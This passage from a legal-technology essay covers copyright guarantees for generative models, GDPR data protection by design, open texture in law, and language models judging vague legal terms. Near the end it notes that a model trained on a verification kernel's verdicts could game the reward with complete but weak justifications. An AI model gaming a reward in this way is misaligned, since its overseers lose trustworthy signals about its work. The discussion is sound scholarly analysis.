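The bound permits copying when the user supplies the protected text. If the prompt is "print the following text" followed by all of song A, even the safe model will print the song with probability close to one, so the real model may copy it every time. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, because nobody would blame a word processor if a user pasted a song into it.

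Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a user can extract a protected work from a combined model even by supplying only ideas, which anyone is free to use. Suppose the prompt describes the plot of a children's book, and q₁ always responds with the book's exact text, while q₂ would write that text with a probability of only 10⁻¹². The lower of the two probabilities is 10⁻¹² for the book and zero for everything else, so their sum, Z, is also 10⁻¹². Dividing the book's lower value by Z gives it a probability of 1. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but k for this prompt is about 40, so the limit it sets is 2⁴⁰ × 10⁻¹², or roughly 1, which allows the model to output the book every time.

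A small k for every prompt would rule out this example, but the bound covers only one prompt at a time, so the risk adds up over many prompts. Cohen also constructs a model with an arbitrarily small k that leaks its entire training set. The model answers each numbered prompt with a coin flip slightly biased towards the corresponding bit of the data, so a user can recover that bit by repeating the prompt many times. No developer would build such a model by accident, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may give useful protection in natural settings.

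Legal scholars have objected to the whole approach. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that such measures are both too strict, because they discourage fair use and the reuse of unprotected material, and too lenient, because one author's expression may be spread across many items in the data. Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, but replies that a developer needs only a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement. Over-blocking is then tolerable, as it was for the chatbot's opening notice, but the condition must not let infringing output through.

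Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a defendant who copied a song cannot escape liability by showing that a model without access to it might have written it too. Cohen concedes this, since the real model did have access. On this view, near access-freeness only makes outputs similar to copyrighted works rare, and provides no defence when one occurs.

### Taking the user's conduct into account

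Cohen's own definition borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's product build a compatible one from a description of what it does. The definition starts with a hypothetical case in which a user works with a model trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. The user is "β-blameless" if the chance of producing something similar to that work, or to any other protected work missing from the training data, is at most β. The training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model.

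This definition covers a whole session of prompts and accounts for what the user already knows. A user who pastes in a song would copy it even in the clean room, so they are not blameless and the guarantee does not protect them. It does protect a user who only describes a plot, since they usually would not copy the book in the clean room.

Cohen proves that differentially private training can satisfy the definition. This kind of training adds noise so that no single item can change the result much, with a parameter ε that limits the change. Leaving out a small correction term, the guarantee is

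κ = (eᵋ × N + 1) × β

where N is the number of protected works that the data draws on. If ε is 5, N is 10,000 and a careful user has a β of one in a billion, the chance of copying is at most about 0.15%. With ten million works, the formula gives a number above one, which guarantees nothing.

The proof also requires that no two items in the data draw on the same protected work. Cohen calls it hopeless to build such a dataset for training a large model from scratch, but thinks it feasible for tens of thousands of items, which could be enough to adapt an existing model. The guarantee would then cover only the added items. Also, nobody, including the user, can measure a user's β. Cohen argues that it can be very small, based largely on the observation that people routinely avoid copying.

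Since a court couldn't check blamelessness, Cohen proposes a simpler rule under which the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts could establish this by examining the data. If the lyrics in the GEMA case appeared on many of the pages OpenAI used, the company would be liable for the outputs under this rule too, and the court wouldn't have to examine the users' prompts.

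## Data protection law and the objection from open texture

EU data protection law requires organisations to build safeguards into their systems, whereas copyright law does not require developers to build them into their models. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A controller must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put the regulation's principles into practice, both when planning a system and while running it. By default, the system may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how long it stores them and who can see them.

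Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, calls the obligation in Article 25 of the GDPR a "qualified duty", because controllers may take account of cost, available technology and the risk to people. According to Tamò-Larrieux, Mayer and Zihlmann, in *Not Hardcoding but Softcoding Data Protection*, controllers need more technical measures when risks are high or the context is sensitive, and fewer when costs are high or the scope is narrow. Article 25 does not list the steps a controller should take. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, compares it to asking for "democracy by design" without saying whether the democracy should be parliamentary or presidential. Regulators still enforce the duty. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined a property company for failing to ensure that personal data such as salary statements was erased.

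### A deletion timer and the duty behind it

The GDPR lets a controller keep personal data in identifiable form for "no longer than is necessary" for its purposes. Suppose a small shop films its customers so that it can identify thieves and vandals. A programmer can write a deletion rule in one line:

```
delete recording when its age exceeds 30 days
```

Unless there is a bug or somebody copies the files, no recording will stay on the disk longer than the retention period. The programmer must still decide which day counts as the first. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that German law, for example, starts counting the day after an event, but on the day itself if the period runs from a named date. Once the programmer has chosen, the rule gives a definite answer for every recording.

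The GDPR does not set the figure of 30 days, though. How long footage is necessary depends on what the shop wants it for and what happened that day. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines on video surveillance that the owner of a small shop would normally notice vandalism the same day, so 24 hours is usually enough. Weekends and holidays can justify a longer period, and an owner who finds damage may keep the footage to take legal action.

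By that standard, the 30-day timer probably under-blocks on ordinary days, because it keeps footage of shoppers four weeks too long. It over-blocks after a theft, because it deletes the evidence on day 31 even if the trial is on day 90.

### Hardcoding and softcoding

In 2014, while the GDPR was still a draft, Koops and Leenes asked in *Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded* what a duty of privacy by design would mean for online businesses. They considered an extreme reading, in which businesses would have to embed the legal requirements in their software, and found it too complicated to work. They concluded that the duty should encourage the right mindset in the people who build and run systems, and should not be read as a demand for automatic compliance.

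Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues looked at the same problem through a prototype toy robot. The robot roams a family's home, takes a picture every few seconds, and plays a song when it recognises a child. Their answer to Koops and Leenes is "softcoding", which keeps legal parameters out of the program and in a public document that the program consults while it runs. For parental consent, this would work roughly as follows:

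1. The robot has a general description of the rule, that children below a certain age need a parent's consent.
2. It determines which country it is in and how old the child is.
3. It looks up that country's age limit, which is 15 in France and 13 in Belgium.
4. It asks the right person for consent, and does not process the child's data without it.

If a family with a 14-year-old moves from Belgium to France, the robot has to ask a parent again. If the limits were hardcoded, somebody would have to install different software. Softcoding suits anything a regulator can publish as a list or a number, such as current encryption standards or the countries companies may freely send data to.

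Softcoding helps much less with vague terms. A public document can state the age of consent in France, but not how long it is necessary to keep a photograph of a living room. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues concede that softcoding does not solve this problem by itself, and only makes a chosen interpretation easier to see and change.

They also found that the rules conflict with each other. The robot has to store a child's date of birth to know when the child is old enough to consent, so it collects more data to comply with a law that limits data collection. The GDPR also lists several legal grounds for processing data, including consent, a contract and the controller's legitimate interests, without ranking them. A program has to test them in some order, so its engineers have to invent a ranking. Choosing the wrong ground can be expensive. The Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000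 for relying on its employees' consent when another ground applied.

Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues would even let users replace the default rules with their own, so that disobedience remains possible. They give the example of a driver who speeds to get a woman in labour to hospital. This may be a good idea for cars, but it gives up compliance by construction, since the program then permits whatever the user's rules permit.

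### Impossible, inaccurate or illegitimate

People who say that law cannot become code may mean that nobody can encode it, that people encode it incorrectly, or that even a correct encoding is an improper way to govern. Different evidence bears on each claim.

Friedrich Waismann gave the best argument for impossibility in *Verifiability* (1945), from which Hart took the term "open texture". Waismann asked what people would say about an animal that looked exactly like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. No definition of "cat" covers these cases, because nobody had reason to consider them. Adding a maximum size to the definition would settle the case of the giant cat but not the resurrected one. More precise rules can remove vagueness, but they cannot cover every case that might arise.

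Hart added that lawmakers have not settled their aims for cases they did not imagine. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had not weighed the park's quiet against a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. Similarly, the drafters of a storage rule may never have considered whether old footage is still "necessary" to a shop that wants to train theft-detection software on it.

Unforeseen cases prevent a perfect match between C and L, but a guarantee is still possible because a programmer can often stay within the settled core. People can also encode large parts of a law despite such cases. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes DAPRECO, a free database that expresses provisions of the GDPR in formal logic.

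Inaccuracy can be measured, and it varies with the law, the encoder and the tools. When Wiles had GPT-4 translate four legal statements into code, three of the translations ran and looked right but encoded the wrong norm, two of which imposed a duty on the wrong people. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and an objection based only on errors like these would weaken as models and tests improved.

The third claim does not depend on errors. Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that self-executing code combines the enactment, interpretation and application of a rule in a single step. A legislature enacts a written law, an agency applies it, and a court makes the final decision on what it means. Because the text can be read in more than one way, whoever applies it has to give reasons, and the person affected can dispute them. A programmer who removes the ambiguity from a rule chooses one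 reading before the rule is applied to anyone.

People could still go to court afterwards. Hildebrandt expects many to do so, because fixed rules will misjudge unforeseen cases, and fears that legislatures would respond to the cost by restricting appeals.

Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, argues that a law requiring compliance by design hands rule-making to software designers, whom nobody elected. Their choices can also be hard to undo. A court can reinterpret a written law without changing a word, but a program keeps enforcing its designer's reading until somebody rewrites it. Some systems run for decades, and the people who understand them may retire or die in that time. Almada gives the example of a social media filter for hate speech. What a society accepts as a joke can change while the filter stays the same.

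Ződi and Bódig (2025) argue in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that guidance is normative only if people can still choose not to comply. The shop's timer hardly threatens anyone's freedom in this sense, because the shop installed it and can switch it off. Customers who think 30 days is too long can complain to a regulator if they know about the timer. The objection has much more force when a government uses code against citizens who cannot see how it works, as in Robodebt.

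Almada would keep design duties and suggests making systems easier to change. Regulators could require logs that trace an outcome to its cause and modular software that lets engineers replace one rule without changing the rest. They could also recall dangerous systems and preserve knowledge about old ones.

Hildebrandt also supports some design duties, and distinguishes "legal by design", which automates compliance, from "legal protection by design", which builds in safeguards such as a right to appeal. Article 25 is one of Hildebrandt's examples of the latter. Another safeguard is to let outsiders test a system, for instance by publishing its source code, since people can hardly contest an output they cannot check. A controller would also have to justify its decision legally, and explaining how the system works would not do that. The shop could explain exactly how its timer works without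 giving any reason for choosing 30 days.

### Building the appeal into the system

Sileno replies to Hildebrandt that if the problem is combining three steps into one, engineers can separate them again. They should assume that any encoding may be wrong and let authorized people appeal against a decision or overrule it at set points. Sileno proposes thinking about such systems in terms of "normware", a level alongside hardware and software made up of directives that guide a system without fully controlling it. A code-driven component carries out its instructions exactly, while a code-guided one also takes account of other directives, which may override them.

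In the shop, one directive would be the timer's instruction to delete a recording. Another might come from a customer who slipped on a wet floor and wants the footage preserved. A separate component would decide between them, and a court order would outrank both. The designers would also have to decide what happens if the conflict isn't resolved. Sileno points out that doing nothing is often not neutral, and here it would keep the recording.

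Normware is a conceptual proposal, so there are no measurements of how well it works. It would answer much of the objection about contesting decisions, but it would weaken the guarantee. Anyone who can overrule the system can do so wrongly, like the agent who can move another person's shares, so the guarantee would cover only the procedure for changing an outcome, not the outcome itself.

### Five ways to handle "necessary"

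The program could ask the shop's manager whether each recording is still necessary, much as Catala asks a taxpayer which home is the principal one. The program can then guarantee that it keeps no recording without a logged answer, and the log identifies who was responsible. But a manager with hundreds of recordings to review may click "yes" every time, so recordings that should be deleted are kept with the manager's approval. If nobody answers, the program has to delete or keep the recording by default, and the programmer who chose that default has made the decision. Hildebrandt asks whether a decision is really a human one when the person doesn't understand it or has no power to depart from the software's suggestion.

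The shop could choose a cautious threshold and delete everything after 24 hours. This keeps C well inside the storage limit, but people other than the shop may need the footage. The GDPR lets people ask a controller to keep data they need for a legal claim, even if the controller no longer needs it. If a customer fell on Monday and asked for the footage on Friday, it would already have been deleted. Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues describe a similar problem with a system that stores so little data that it cannot easily restore a forgotten password. They see this as contrary to the GDPR, which balances interests rather than simply minimising data.

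**Let exceptions defeat the rule.** A short timer does less damage if certain events can stop it:

```
delete after 3 days
    unless staff have reported an incident
    unless a customer has asked to preserve the recording
```

Suppose the shop makes 1,000 daily recordings. On 980 of those days nothing happens. Fifteen recordings show damage that staff notice on the second or third day, and five show thefts that come to light at a stocktake on day 20. Each of these 20 cases takes 90 days to resolve. Without exceptions, a timer of 30 days or less would destroy the evidence in all 20. With an exception for reported incidents, the results depend on the timer:

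| Timer | Extra days of storage for uneventful recordings, beyond the first day | Incidents whose footage is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 20 |
| 3 days | 1,960 | 5 |
| 30 days | 28,420 | 0 |

The exception helps a great deal, but the table cannot show which timer is lawful. Moving from 3 days to 30 saves the footage of five thefts but adds 26,460 days of storage for recordings of people who did nothing wrong. Somebody has to weigh one against the other to decide what is "necessary", and would still have to do so if more accurate data improved the figures.

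The programmer also has to foresee every exception. If investigators need the footage because a fire started next door, neither exception applies and the timer deletes it. The programmer could add "or for another good reason", but a person would then have to judge the reason. The exceptions can also allow too much, since a manager might report a trivial incident to keep watching an employee.

In the 1980s, Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot, who had helped write the British Nationality Act as a computer program, proposed that a program could represent open texture with rules that support opposite conclusions. The program would show the user the arguments on each side and leave the decision to the user. Later researchers have tried to make more use of past decisions. Heydari and Leowald describe the philosopher John Horty's account, in which each decision ranks the reasons on one side above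 those on the other.

Suppose a court lets a shop keep footage for six months because a customer has threatened to sue, even though other shoppers are visible. The ruling ranks the threatened lawsuit above the privacy of bystanders. In a later case with only these two reasons, the shop may keep the footage. If there are bystanders but no threatened lawsuit or other reason to keep the footage, the shop must delete it. But if the camera also recorded people's prescriptions at a pharmacy counter, the case contains a reason that no court has ranked, and the program cannot determine whether the shop may keep the footage.

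Heydari and Leowald expect such gaps to shrink as decisions accumulate. That seems right for common situations, but new technology keeps producing new reasons, and higher courts can reject an established ranking. In one of their own examples, a US appeals court decided that a dredge was not a vessel because of an earlier decision about a construction platform. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2005, so a program that had faithfully encoded the earlier case would have classified the dredge incorrectly.

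**A language model could judge** whether the shop still needs a recording by reading the incident reports and emails about it. It would probably treat the fire next door as a good reason to keep the footage, even though nobody had listed fires as an exception. But it could also keep recordings it should delete or delete ones it should keep, and the shop could not predict which it would keep. The model's written reasons might help a customer contest a decision, but they would not show that the model would decide the next case the same way.

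### Checking the structure and leaving the judgment open

Heydari and Leowald propose a compromise in which a language model writes a legal argument in a formal language based on Catala, and a small separate program, the kernel, checks it. For something like a deadline, the kernel can prove that the answer follows from the encoded rules. For a contested term, it checks only that the argument deals with every required question in the right order and that each conclusion follows from its premises.

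The main example is the power of the US Congress to regulate commerce between states. One branch of the test involves five factors, such as whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. The model must mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral, and write a justification. The kernel rejects the argument if any factor is missing, but it doesn't check whether the justifications are sound.

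The same method would fit the GDPR's ground of legitimate interests, which Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues divide into three tests. The controller's interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary to achieve it, and the effects on people must not outweigh it. A program could refuse to keep footage until the shop had answered a question on each test. This would be compliance by construction with a duty to consider the questions, and it would leave a record that a regulator could examine. But a shop that wrote "needed for security" each time would also pass, so the check would fail to block much unlawful storage unless somebody read the answers.

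The structure of an argument can also be contested. Under Heydari and Leowald's kernel, if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot rescue the regulation. The Supreme Court came close to saying this in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), but expressly declined to adopt a categorical rule. The kernel would therefore over-block by rejecting some arguments that the Court left open, even though this part of the system was supposed to be neutral.

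Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they have not tested their design against other legal AI systems. They want to use the kernel's verdicts to train the model, and argue that the model could not game this reward because the kernel never rewards an output it cannot certify. This reasoning is convincing for deadlines, but for contested terms the kernel certifies only the form of the argument, so a model could earn the reward with a complete set of weak justifications.

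### Would better language models weaken the objection?

Better models weaken part of the objection from open texture. If a model can apply "necessary" to a situation nobody foresaw, programmers no longer have to list every situation in advance, which was the main practical difficulty with exceptions. But the model applies the term at run time, after the facts have arisen, so nobody can prove beforehand that every result will fall inside L. Designers also still make some choices in advance. If the model estimates an 80% chance that a recording is necessary, somebody has already decided whether 80% is enough. Hildebrandt makes this point about insurance contracts that raise the premium when a car detects a set level of driver fatigue.

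Older models were not very consistent in tests. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked three leading models which side should win in 500 disputes drawn from real cases. Even with the settings that should make a model most predictable, the models changed their answers on about 10% to 50% of the questions, depending on the model. These were hard cases in which both sides had serious arguments, so the models were probably more consistent on easy ones.

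In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Choi found that models' judgments about the ordinary meaning of legal terms were also highly sensitive to how the question was worded. Purushothama and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), and the models' judgments agreed only weakly to moderately with those of ordinary people. A shop owner could therefore get a more favourable answer, even without meaning to, by asking "Is there any reason to keep this?" instead of "Is this still necessary?"

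Clearer instructions can reduce the disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two remedies borrowed from law on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as an agency might. The other was to give models principles for interpreting the rules, like those that guide judges. Both made a panel of models agree more often. All these studies used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may well be more consistent.

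Consistency is easy to increase, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Suppose a model answers "keep" 70% of the time for a particular recording. If the shop runs it five times and takes the majority answer, it will get "keep" about 84% of the time. That is an improvement if "keep" is right, but if the law requires deletion, voting has raised the error rate from 70% to 84%. If no court has decided the question, a perfectly consistent model would settle it for every shop that used it. This is Almada's worry about designers on a larger scale, because one company's model could fix the meaning of "necessary" for thousands of businesses.

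The meaning could also change without warning when the provider replaces the model. The new version may keep recordings that the old one would have deleted, although no legislature, regulator or court has changed anything. A shop could find the differences by running its past cases through the new version before switching, but someone would still have to decide which interpretation of the law was correct.
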